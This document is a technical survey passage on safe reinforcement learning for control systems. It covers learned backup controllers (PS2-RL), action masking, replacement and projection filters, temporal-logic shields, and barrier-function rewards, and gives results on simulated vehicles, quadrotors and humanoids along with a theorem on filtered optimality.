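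### PS2-RL: learning the backup

Engineers can usually design a backup by hand for states near a resting point, such as a drone's hover, but designing a good one for a tumbling drone is much harder. In June 2026, Yun, Li and Azizan of MIT published PS2-RL ("provably safe, yet scalable reinforcement learning"), which uses a neural network to learn the backup.

The method begins with the base set. Engineers choose a state in which the system can remain at rest or in steady motion, approximate the dynamics near it by linear equations, and compute a linear controller that brings small errors back to zero. The same calculation supplies a Lyapunov function,

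L(e) = eᵀPe,

where e is the vector of errors and P a matrix that makes L positive for every error except zero. The states with L ≤ c form an ellipsoid around the chosen state. If c is small enough, the ellipsoid contains no failure states, the controller never asks for more than the motors can deliver, and L falls everywhere in it except at the centre. These three facts certify the base set. It may be tiny. In a lane-keeping test with a lane limit of 1.8 metres to either side, it reached only 0.21 metres from the centre.

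Next, a network learns to reach the base set from outside. If it arrives after N steps without failing, its score is βᴺ, where β is below 1. Otherwise the score is zero. With β = 0.92, as in the lane-keeping test, a safe arrival after 10 steps scores 0.43 and one after 20 steps scores 0.19. The network therefore learns to arrive quickly, but gives priority to avoiding failure. Speed matters because only states from which it arrives within time T count as recoverable. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can maximise this score.

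The complete backup uses the network outside the base set and the linear controller inside it. It stays fixed while a second network learns the task. The second network's last stage is a projection layer, which adjusts each proposed action as little as possible to satisfy the safety conditions. To find these conditions, the layer simulates the backup from the current state and picks points along the path. At each point, it computes how the safety margin would change if the current action changed, which gives a linear inequality. A further inequality requires the path to keep ending in the base set. The backup's action always satisfies these inequalities, so the layer always has a solution.

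Because the layer is differentiable, the learning algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposed action would affect the adjusted one. The second network therefore learns its task with the restriction in place.

### Why the network needs no certificate

The network that learned the backup does not need to be proven correct, because the simulation checks whether each path it produces returns to the base set. If the network has learned badly, the simulated path hits an obstacle or runs out of time, and the starting state does not count as recoverable.

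Suppose the car's backup were a network that had learned to coast for a second before braking. From 20 metres per second, the car would need 60 metres to stop instead of 40. The simulation would include the second of coasting, so the filter would keep the car 60 metres away. The mistake would restrict the agent more but would not endanger it, and even a useless network would not shrink the base set.

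A learned Lyapunov function or a learned V is riskier, because the network's output determines whether a state or an action is treated as safe. The base set needs a proof, because a simulation covers only a limited time and the system has to stay safe after that.

Yun and colleagues proved that if the system starts in a recoverable state and the model is exact, the system stays safe whatever the second network proposes, even before that network has learned anything. This guarantee doesn't cover training the first network. Those training runs end when the system reaches either the base set or the failure set, so the network learns partly by failing. It therefore has to be trained in simulation, which the method requires anyway.

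### Results in three and ten dimensions

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks that an agent could do perfectly only by breaking the safety rule. In the first, a vehicle with a three-dimensional state had to follow a wavy line that swings 2.5 metres to either side, in a lane with a limit of 1.8 metres. In the second, a quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres, under a 3-metre ceiling. The quadrotor's state has ten dimensions, with three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation.

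They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 trials with each resulting policy. The errors in the table are typical distances from the path the agent was supposed to follow.

| Method | Lane: sideways error | Lane: safe trials | Loop: position error | Loop: safe trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
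| Barrier function filter | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Large penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Small penalty | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Limit on expected violations, SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Limit on expected violations, CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

The line leaves the lane, so an agent that keeps to the lane could not have a sideways error much below 0.35 metres. PS2-RL's error of 0.53 metres is therefore closer to the best possible result than it may seem. SAC-Lagrangian and the agent with a small penalty matched that error only by leaving the lane in most trials.

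Although the large penalty offers no guarantee, it kept the vehicle in its lane in every trial and exceeded the ceiling by at most 4 millimetres. But its errors were about twice those of PS2-RL. Yun and colleagues attribute the occasional violations under model predictive shielding to rapid switching between the agent and the backup.

Comparing the two backups shows the effect of learning most directly, because everything else stayed the same. In the lane-keeping task, the learned backup raised the share of recoverable states from 23 to 33 per cent. For the quadrotor, it raised the share from 60 to 84 per cent in a sample of states relevant to the loop, and from 35.5 to 69.3 per cent near the ceiling, where the agent most needs freedom.

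Yun and colleagues could also compare the recoverable set with the largest one, because Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can compute the largest set in three dimensions. They trained a new backup and gave it three seconds instead of one to reach the base set. At the vehicle's target speed, the new backup's recoverable set covered 98 per cent of the largest set.

The barrier filter did badly on the loop because it could not use rotation to avoid the ceiling. Tilting a quadrotor affects its height only indirectly, by redirecting the thrust, which changes the speed and then the height. The barrier condition that Yun and colleagues used for comparison covered only thrust. A two-second simulation of the backup includes the effects of rotation, so PS2-RL can adjust all four of the quadrotor's controls.

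### Cost and remaining limits

For the quadrotor, the projection layer solves a problem with four unknowns and 110 inequalities. Each decision takes 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor, and the quadrotor needs one every 20 milliseconds. When Yun and colleagues added a wall on each side, the number of inequalities rose to 312 and the time per decision to 0.82 milliseconds. The policies stayed safe in all 10,000 trials. Learning the backup took about 40 minutes. Learning the task took almost 13 hours, but that training time matters only for performance.

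In the straightforward version of the simulation, the work grows with the cube of the number of state dimensions, so going from five dimensions to ten multiplies it by eight. On a grid with 30 points per dimension, the work grows exponentially, and the same change multiplies it by about 24 million. Ten dimensions are still few for a robot, and a humanoid has dozens. Kushwaha and Biron name high-dimensional systems as one of the main barriers to using Lyapunov and barrier methods in practice.

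The trials show that the layer works as the proof requires, even though it checks the path only at separate points. They do not test the assumption that the model is exact, because the vehicle and quadrotor were simulated with the same equations the layer used. Yun and colleagues leave disturbances, uncertain dynamics, limits that depend on what a robot perceives, and tests on real hardware to future work.

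When the layer was removed from the best trained quadrotor policy, the quadrotor broke through the ceiling in every one of 1,000 trials, by an average of half a metre at the worst point. The network had learned to rely on the layer's corrections instead of avoiding the ceiling by itself. Adding the layer to a policy trained without any restriction made that policy safe at once, but its errors were much larger. Training with the layer in place cut them by 41 to 45 per cent.

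## Removing, replacing or adjusting unsafe actions during learning

When a PS2-RL agent proposes an unsafe action, its last layer moves the proposal to the nearest action that the filter can certify. Other designs impose a safe action set differently. Krasowski and colleagues sort them into three groups:

- Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses.
- Replacement lets the agent propose anything, but swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action, such as the backup controller's or one drawn at random.
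- Projection moves an unsafe proposal to the nearest safe action.

Perkins and Barto used masking when they gave an agent a menu of descending controllers, and their wrapper is a form of replacement. The same safety proof applies to all three groups of methods, because the system only carries out safe actions. The methods differ in how much the filter must compute and how well the agent learns.

### One proposal under each method

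The car from the previous section is 50 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second, with one decision per second. In this example, it can accelerate or brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, so its actions range from −5 to +5. It has to brake at 2.34 or harder to stay safe, so the safe actions range from −5 to −2.34. The table shows what the car does if the agent's network outputs +1, which is unsafe, or −3, which is safe.

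| Method | Output +1 | Output −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Masking by rescaling | −3.4 | −4.5 |
| Replacement with full braking | −5 | −3 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | Between −5 and −2.34 | −3 |
| Projection | −2.34 | −3 |

Masking is simplest when the agent chooses from a list. Suppose the policy would coast with a probability of 70 per cent, brake at 3 with 20 per cent and brake at 5 with 10 per cent. Coasting is unsafe here, so masking removes it and scales up the other two probabilities to 67 and 33 per cent. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues proposed squeezing the full range into the safe one. The output +1 lies 60 per cent of the way from −5 to +5, so the car carries out the action 60 per cent of the way from −5 to −2.34. This changes safe outputs too. (They used the formula only where both ranges have the same centre, which the car's do not, but the arithmetic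 is the same.)

Projection changes the agent's proposal the least, but it leaves the car at the edge of the safe set. After a second of braking at 2.34, the car is 31.2 metres from the wall and needs all of that distance to stop, so its only safe action is full braking. If the filter had replaced the proposal with full braking, the car would have had 10 metres to spare. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, a few unsafe proposals in a row similarly left the agent with very little choice. Small numerical errors at the edge also left some of their projection problems without a solution, so they needed a fallback.

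Replacement needs the least computation because the filter only has to check the proposed action and have one safe action available, whereas masking needs a description of the whole safe set. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem and needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist for a list of actions such as "open the valve" and "sound the alarm".

### What the learner records

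After each step, a learning algorithm records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the agent proposed +1 and the car braked at 2.34, the designer has to decide which action goes into the record. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options:

- The proposed action: +1, with the reward and next state that the braking produced.
- The executed action: −2.34, with the same reward and next state.
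- The proposed action with a penalty: +1, with a lower reward because the filter had to intervene.
- Both: one record of −2.34 with its true reward and another of +1 with the penalty.

With the first option, the record is correct for the car and filter together, even though the car never accelerated. Proposing +1 in this state leads to braking at 2.34, so the agent learns as if the filter were part of the world.

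Which option works best depends partly on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, are designed to learn from actions that the current policy has just chosen, but the executed action may be one that this policy would almost never choose. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions chosen in any way, so they can use the executed action more easily.

### Corrections to Q-learning

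Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, analyzed mathematically how a filter affects learning. In their version of Q-learning, Q(s, a) estimates the total future cost of taking action a in state s, and the policy picks the action with the lowest Q. They showed that projecting this action onto the safe set may not give the best safe action, even if Q is exact for every safe action.

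Suppose a robot faces an obstacle, and Q is lowest for driving straight on. Projection replaces this action with the nearest safe one, a 20-degree right turn, which leads to a long detour with a total cost of 30. A 25-degree left turn is also safe and has a total cost of only 12. The robot would turn left if it skipped the projection and took the safe action with the lowest Q.

The learning update needs the same restriction. Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards

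c + γ min Q(s′, a′),

where c is the cost just incurred, γ the discount factor and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. If the filter never lets the agent try an unsafe action, Q has no data on it and may still have its starting value, such as 0. An unrestricted minimum would then use this 0 even if the cheapest safe action costs 12, and s′ would look far better than it is. Gros and colleagues therefore take the minimum over safe actions only. Sarsa, the algorithm that Perkins and Barto used, needs no such change, because its update uses the next action that the agent actually takes.

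The problem with projection arises when Q describes executed actions. If the robot's learner records its proposed actions instead, Q assigns a cost of 30 to proposing to drive straight on, and the learner can learn to propose the left turn.

### Corrections to policy gradients

Policy gradient algorithms adjust the parameters θ of a policy π directly, in the direction that improves expected performance. If the policy gives a single action for each state, the algorithm asks how a small change in θ would change the action, and how that would change the result. With projection in between, Gros and colleagues showed that the correct gradient is

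E[∇π(s) · M(s) · ∇A(s, a)],

where the first gradient is with respect to θ and the second with respect to the executed action a. The advantage A compares an action with the policy's usual performance in that state. The matrix M removes the part of each change that the projection would cancel.

For example, suppose an agent controls a car's acceleration and steering, and the filter is currently limiting only the acceleration. M then keeps changes in steering and sets changes in acceleration to zero. An algorithm that leaves out M gets a biased estimate of the gradient because it treats every proposed action as if the car had carried it out, so it may keep adjusting the proposed acceleration to no effect.

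Many policies instead draw their action at random from a distribution. Projection sends a whole range of proposals to the same point on the edge of the safe set, so the executed actions no longer have an ordinary probability density. Gros and colleagues proved that the algorithm can avoid this difficulty by using

E[∇ log π(proposed action | s) · A(s, executed action)].

In words, the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of what the agent proposed according to how well the executed action turned out.

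Projection discards information that correcting the gradient does not restore. For the car in the table, proposing +1 or +3 leads to the same braking at 2.34, so the outcome doesn't show the learner that +1 is the smaller error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. A penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction removes it. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 11.2 for proposing +1 and 28.5 for proposing +3, which pushes the learner towards the safe range.

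### The benchmark on two balancing tasks

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection in simulation on two tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. The quadrotor task had a six-dimensional state, two controls and random disturbances. For each task, all methods used the same control-invariant set. They trained agents with five algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and separate versions of PPO for continuous and discrete actions) and ran every combination with ten random seeds.

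The restricted agents never broke a safety constraint, while the unrestricted ones did so during training, even after their performance had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward of the three methods when the learner recorded its proposed actions. It also had the lowest intervention rate.

Both replacement and projection worked best with a penalty for intervention. With the penalty, the restricted agents outperformed the average of the unrestricted ones. A constant penalty was enough. This penalty is less risky than the penalties for accidents discussed at the start. Because the filter stays in place, a badly chosen weight can make the agent perform worse but cannot cause a crash.

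On the quadrotor, recording the executed action improved results with projection and worsened them with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. The problem was most noticeable with PPO. In the final pendulum tests, where the best possible score is zero, continuous PPO with projection scored −1.14 on average after learning from executed actions, and the filter changed 76 per cent of its actions. After learning from proposed actions with a penalty, it scored −0.07 and needed almost no corrections. TD3, an off-policy algorithm, scored about −0.07 with projection even when it learned from executed actions.

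Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a resting point that is also safe, so a penalty for unsafe proposals rarely conflicts with the goal. The comparison also put continuous masking at a disadvantage, because the rescaling method can only use box-shaped safe sets and so may exclude many safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more complex tasks.

### What later experiments confirm

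Later evidence supports the penalty better than it supports the ranking of the three methods. Markgraf and colleagues, including Krasowski and Gros, tested only projection, in simulations of a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system, and a vehicle that had to take the shortest path to a goal among obstacles. With A2C, an on-policy algorithm, penalties greatly improved performance on the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, slightly improved it on the energy task, and slightly worsened it on the vehicle task. The shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so an agent that avoids triggering the filter may take a longer one. Large penalties also harmed some of the pendulum agents.

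Markgraf and colleagues mainly asked whether the filter should be part of the environment or part of the policy. In the first case, the learner only observes the results of its proposals. In the second, as in PS2-RL, it calculates how changing a proposal would change the filter's output. They proved that the best achievable result is the same either way. For A2C, the two designs also produce identical updates. But for TD3, whose policy gives a single action in each state, the results differed. Without penalties, putting the filter inside the policy did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and several training runs failed to converge.

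Action aliasing explains the difference. When the filter is inside the policy, the calculated effect of a change towards or away from the safe set is exactly zero whenever the filter is active. When the filter is outside the policy, the learner has to estimate from data that different unsafe proposals lead to the same result, and errors in its estimates may leave a slope that the policy can follow. Markgraf and colleagues also tested two versions of the internal filter with a penalty term added to the policy's training. The better version matched or beat the external filter with penalties on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

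Evidence on the ranking is still piecemeal. Krasowski and colleagues cite two studies, neither of which compared all three methods. Brosowsky and colleagues found that their masking method for self-driving cars learned slightly faster than projection, and Ceusters and colleagues found that a fixed safe action worked better than a random one in an energy system. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that projection may still be the best choice for a designer who already has a barrier function or predictive filter.

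### Shields for rules about sequences of events

The filters described so far keep a system inside a set of states. Some safety rules instead concern the order and timing of events. For example, a valve may have to stay open for at least three seconds each time the agent opens it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives this example and shows how to enforce such rules with a program called a shield.

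Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A program translates the rule into a finite automaton, which keeps track of the relevant history. For the valve, the automaton records only whether the valve is open and, if so, whether it has been open for one second, two seconds or longer. The engineers also supply a finite model of how the environment may respond to actions. The program combines the automaton and the model into a game that the environment wins if the agent breaks the rule. It then works backwards to find all the states from which the agent can keep to the rule for ever, however the environment responds, much as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does on a grid. The shield allows the actions that keep the game in those states.

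Suppose the valve fills a 10-litre tank at one or two litres per second and, once opened, must stay open for three seconds. The tank must not overflow. At 4 litres, the agent may open the valve, because three seconds can add at most 6 litres. At 5 litres, the shield forbids opening it, because the level could reach 11 litres before the valve can close.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield masks unsafe actions by giving the agent a list of only the safe ones. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if necessary. In one version, the agent ranks several actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. If none of the ranked actions is safe, the shield picks a safe unranked action at random.

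The finite model must include everything the real system might do that matters for the rule, but it can leave out the rest. For a car approaching a wall, engineers could divide the road into cells 10 metres long. The shield would then receive only the car's cell, so it would have to treat the car as being at the end nearest the wall. It could therefore make the car brake up to 10 metres earlier than necessary. A barrier function avoids this by using the exact distance, but its basic form does not track how long a valve has been open, so an engineer would have to add that time to the state.

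Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the computation can stay manageable because it depends on the rule and the abstract model, not on parts of the system irrelevant to safety. But Krasowski and colleagues consider the method practical only for small sets of discrete states, because the work of building the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Training with a filter and a barrier reward

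A filter that corrects every mistake may leave the agent with no reason to stop making them. In *CBF-RL* (October 2025), Yang, Werner and colleagues addressed this by combining a filter with a reward based on the same control barrier function. They wanted a humanoid robot to be able to act without the filter after training. Such a robot has little time and computing power for each decision, and noisy position estimates from its sensors can make a filter unreliable.

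They start from a simplified robot whose velocity v the agent can set directly. The function h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, and the barrier condition is

∇h · v ≥ −αh,

where ∇h points away from the obstacle. If the agent's proposal breaks the condition, the filter changes v just enough to satisfy it. With a single condition, a short formula gives the answer, so the program can filter thousands of simulated robots at once without running an optimisation routine. The agent also receives the reward

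min(∇h · v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1,

where v is the proposed velocity and v_safe the filtered one. The first term measures how far the proposal breaks the condition, and the rest measures how much the filter had to change it. Both are zero when the proposal is safe.

For example, suppose the robot is 1 metre from an obstacle, α is 1 per second and σ is 0.5. If the agent proposes to drive straight at the obstacle at 2 metres per second, the filter cuts the speed to 1 metre per second. The first term is −2 + 1 = −1 and the rest is e⁻⁴ − 1 ≈ −0.98, for a total of −1.98. In the navigation experiment, Yang and colleagues multiplied this total by 100, while reaching the goal earned only 1 point, in addition to rewards for progress on the way.

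The experiment compared agents trained with both parts, with either part alone and with neither. The table shows how many of 1,000 random test courses each agent completed.

| Training | Filter on in tests | Filter off in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

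With the filter off, the agent trained only with a filter did worse than the agent that had never had one. Like the PS2-RL quadrotor that broke through its ceiling, it had learned to rely on the corrections. The barrier reward accounts for almost all of the improvement when the filter is off. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 courses. The filter's contribution was clearer when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion. With the filter off, the agent trained with both the filter and the reward then completed 91.7 per cent of the courses, compared with 87.6 per cent for the agent trained only with the reward. The filter also prevented collisions during training, which the reward alone cannot do.

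Yang and colleagues then trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it on the real robot without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high without seeing them, whereas a robot trained without the barrier method caught its feet and stumbled.

### Barrier rewards at an intersection

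In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (May 2026) left out the filter and used the barrier function only as a reward. They simulated a four-way intersection with small connected vehicles that share their positions and speeds. A filter would have to satisfy a separate condition for each pair of vehicles, which means 45 conditions for ten vehicles, and correcting one vehicle's action may affect its safety with respect to the other nine. They wanted to avoid solving this problem at every step.

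Their program inserts the vehicles' chosen actions into each barrier condition and penalizes any violation in proportion to its size, up to a maximum of 1. The reward therefore depends on what the vehicles are about to do, whereas a penalty for being too close is the same whether two vehicles are driving apart or about to collide.

They compared this reward with one based on distance and another based on the estimated time until two vehicles collide if neither changes its velocity. In each 60-second test, the vehicles earned a point for every successful exit and lost one for every collision, with a small deduction for uncomfortable driving.

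| Reward used in training | Mean score over all settings | Standard deviation across settings | Best score | Correction a filter would make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The last column covers the best-scoring policy for each reward. Xu and Alrifaee carried out each policy's original actions and calculated how much a barrier filter would have changed them.

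The barrier reward's main advantage was that it was easier to tune. Its best policy scored only 10 per cent higher than the best time-to-collision policy, but the barrier reward did well at every setting tested, while the other two rewards often produced negative scores. This may be partly due to the choice of settings, since the barrier reward had one safety parameter to vary and the others had two. The scores alone are also a poor measure of safety, because a score of about 8 could come from eight exits without a collision or twelve exits with four collisions.

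### Removing the filter after training

Neither study provides a guarantee for a policy running without a filter. Yang and colleagues proved a safety theorem, but it applies only to a controller that satisfies the barrier condition in every state. A filter ensures this by correcting each action. A learned policy may satisfy the condition in most states and break it in a few, and the theorem does not establish how rare those states are.

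Even with the filter on, the theorem covers only the simplified robot and allows for a small error. If the controller acts every Δt seconds, then after k steps

h ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏh₀ − μ/(αΔt),

where h₀ is the starting value and μ limits the error from treating h as a straight line during one step. The last term vanishes as the steps become shorter, but for any fixed step length h may fall slightly below zero. The designer can cover this with a safety margin.

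The tests without a filter do not establish such a margin. In the navigation experiment, the best-trained agent failed on 7.3 per cent of the courses without its filter and 1 per cent with it. At the intersection, the filter would have made small corrections even to the best policy. Training with a barrier reward therefore reduces the need for a filter but does not eliminate it. A designer who removes the filter needs a separate proof that the learned policy is safe, and no general method can provide one for systems with continuous states.

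## Whether restriction lowers the best achievable performance

In October 2025, Oh and colleagues at Princeton and Johns Hopkins proved that, with the right filter in place during training and afterwards, an agent can do as well as the best policy that never fails. Researchers have often assumed that restricting an agent must worsen its performance to some degree, and in most of the 2002 experiments, the restricted agents did end up with slightly worse policies than the freer ones.

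### Reasons to expect a loss

A restriction may remove good actions along with dangerous ones. It may also distort learning, for example through action aliasing. Gros and colleagues showed that if a policy is learned without regard to the filter, projecting its actions may not give the best safe policy. They did not measure the loss in performance, which they expected to depend on the problem.

An agent that has never trained with the filter may also propose unsafe actions step after step, and the filter has to correct each one. Engineers call the resulting jerky motion chattering. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured its effect on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. The allowed space was 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so the quadrotor could not follow the path exactly without breaking a constraint.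 A perfect flight would have scored 250.

A policy trained without a predictive filter scored 222 when run without it, but only 200 when the filter was added. A policy trained with the filter, a penalty for corrections and safe starting states scored 214 with the filter on, and its motor commands changed less than half as fast. The first policy broke the constraints when it scored 222, so the constraints account for at least part of the gap between 222 and 214. The 14-point gap between 200 and 214 comes from training the first policy in the ordinary way. These figures are rough, since scores typically varied by about 15 points.

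The contrast was clearer on a real drone. With the filter on, the same two kinds of policy scored 264 and 316 out of 375. However, a policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for breaking constraints scored 312. Most of the gap therefore came from not having learned the constraints, rather than from not having learned about the filter.

### The filtered decision process

Oh and colleagues add a failure set to a Markov decision process. The agent has to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that, with probability 1, never enter the failure set. Let Ω* be the largest safe set and A_safe(s) its safe action set in state s.

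A filter φ takes the state s and the proposed action a and returns the action φ(s, a) that the system carries out. Oh and colleagues call it perfect, or least-restrictive, if it meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

- φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s), whatever the agent proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already in A_safe(s).

The first condition makes the filter safe and the second stops it from interfering without need.

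The filtered decision process treats this filter as part of the environment. Its states are those in Ω*, and the agent may propose any action. If the agent proposes a in state s, the next state and the reward are those that φ(s, a) would produce in the original process. The agent does not need to know that the filter exists, and no action it proposes can lead to failure.

### The theorem and its proof

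The theorem assumes that:

- Ω* contains at least one state and includes its own boundary, and the states, actions, probabilities and rewards meet some technical conditions that let the expectations make sense.
- Every training run starts in Ω*.
- The probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards stay within fixed bounds.
- A perfect filter exists and does not change over time.

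The discount factor γ must also be below 1. Under these assumptions, Oh and colleagues make three claims. First, the system stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever algorithm the agent uses. Second, any algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes with fixed probabilities, bounded rewards and discounting also converges in the filtered process. Third, if a policy's value is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, the same policy run through the filter in the original process has a value within ε of the best safe policy's.

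The first claim follows by induction from the filter's first condition. The second holds because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards. The learner only receives states, proposed actions, rewards and next states, so a proof of convergence applies to it unchanged, provided the algorithm still explores enough. Alshiekh and colleagues had already used this argument for shields in 2017. They pointed out that the shield must choose replacement actions by a fixed rule, since otherwise the agent's environment would change as it learned.

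For the third claim, Oh and colleagues first show that the filter forbids no action that a safe policy could take. The states from which a policy is certain never to fail form a control-invariant set, because the policy can only move from one such state to another. Ω* must contain all of these states, since adding any that were missing would produce a larger safe set, and Ω* is already the largest. A policy that may leave Ω* therefore has some chance of failing.

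The proof then compares two equations for the best achievable value V(s). In the filtered process,

V(s) = max over all a of {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)]},

where r is the reward and s′ the state that follows φ(s, a). For safe policies in the original process,

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of {r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]},

where s′ follows a. As a runs through all the actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. It is never unsafe, by the first condition, and it covers every safe action, because the filter leaves a safe proposal unchanged. The two maxima are therefore equal.

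Each equation has only one bounded solution. If we put two candidates for V into the right-hand side, the largest difference between the results is at most γ times the largest difference between the candidates. The right-hand side leaves a solution unchanged, so two solutions cannot differ when γ < 1. Since the two equations are the same, the best value in the filtered process equals the best value of any safe policy in the original process. A policy's proposed actions also give the same return in the filtered process as the filtered actions give in the original one. So if a policy is within ε of the best value in the filtered process, its filtered actions are within ε of the best safe value in the original process.

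An agent that learns to propose the best safe action can therefore always take it, as with the left turn in the previous section. The proof doesn't depend on which action replaces an unsafe one, so projection and full braking lead to the same optimum, although the choice between them may affect how easily the agent learns.

Penalizing unsafe proposals does not change the optimum either, at least in principle. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that an optimal policy can propose its safe actions directly and never incur the penalty. In practice, a policy that chooses its actions partly at random may incur it whenever it operates close to the limit, so training favors staying farther away. When they raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 100, the simulated quadrotor's score fell from 214 to 202.

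### Experiments in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on two simulated car tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. In Goal, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing a wall. Each observation had 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to compute the largest safe set on a grid, so the team used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates the safety value V.

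They built two filters from these parts. The value-based filter overrides a proposed action when the network predicts danger. The rollout-based filter simulates the action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the simulated car safely slows almost to a stop. Only the value-based filter depends on the network's predictions being correct.

For comparison, they trained two agents without a filter. One used SAC, a standard algorithm, and each trial ended when the agent broke a constraint, so it lost any later rewards. The other used CPO, which limits the expected number of violations. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

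With the rollout-based filter, the car never broke a constraint in either task. With the value-based filter it sometimes did, but less often than with SAC or CPO. In Goal, both filtered agents ended with about the same return as SAC. CPO had a much lower return, though it caught up when training continued. In Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and got a clearly higher return than the others. CPO had learned almost nothing useful by the end of the 150,000 steps, and even with further training it only matched SAC and the value-based filter.

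The absence of violations is a limited result, because the counts cover only the training of the task policy. They leave out the two million steps that the fallback policy had already trained for in simulation. The filter led to a higher return in Circle by making a good policy easier to find, not by raising the optimum. An unfiltered agent could also do anything a filtered agent can do safely, so SAC must have failed to find the best policy.

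The theorem requires the agent to train with the filter, though the agent need not know the filter is there. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this requirement on a similar circle task with a learned filter. The agent earned a reward of 19.2 when it trained with the filter and 9.0 when it trained without it.

### The price of safety itself

The theorem compares the filtered agent only with policies that never fail. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for reaching its goal, with a discount factor of 0.9 for each step it takes. The shortest route takes two steps along a ledge, from which the robot falls one time in twenty and then earns nothing. The shortest safe route takes three steps. The ledge is worth

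0.95 × 10 × 0.9² ≈ 7.70,

and the safe route is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. A filter that rules out the ledge costs the agent about 5 per cent of its expected reward. No training method can recover this loss, because it follows from the decision to forbid falls.

Restriction may lower performance only slightly when safety and the task seldom conflict. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk at a given velocity without letting any part of its body enter a protected area, such as the space around a person. The robot stayed out of the area in 80.4 per cent of trials without a filter and in 99.95 per cent with their learned filter, while keeping 97 per cent of its return. The 3 per cent loss may come partly from errors in the filter as well as from the safety requirement itself, since nobody knows the largest safe set for such a robot.

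### The cost of an over-cautious filter

If the robot's filter also blocks the safe three-step route by mistake and leaves only a six-step route, the best available return falls 27 per cent, from 7.29 to 10 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 5.31. If the filter blocks the six-step route too, the robot never reaches the goal.

The proof works for any control-invariant set Ω without failure states, not just the largest. The filtered agent can then do as well as the best policy that stays in Ω. How much performance is lost depends on which states Ω leaves out. Excluding a safe corner doesn't lower the best achievable performance if the robot has no reason to go there, but blocking the only short route to the goal can lower it a lot.

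Zhang and colleagues measured the loss in performance on a problem small enough to solve exactly. A cart moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 1 and must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre. The reward is highest at a distance of 2, so the agent always has a reason to break the limit. The best safe policy moves the cart to the edge of the allowed range and stops it there. All returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

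| Controller | Return | Safe trials |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, calculated exactly | −219.37 | 100% |
| Agent with an exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| Agent with a learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| Agent trained without the learned filter | −230.45 | 97.5% |
| Agent with a cautious filter | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Agent with a lax filter | −187.46 | 0% |

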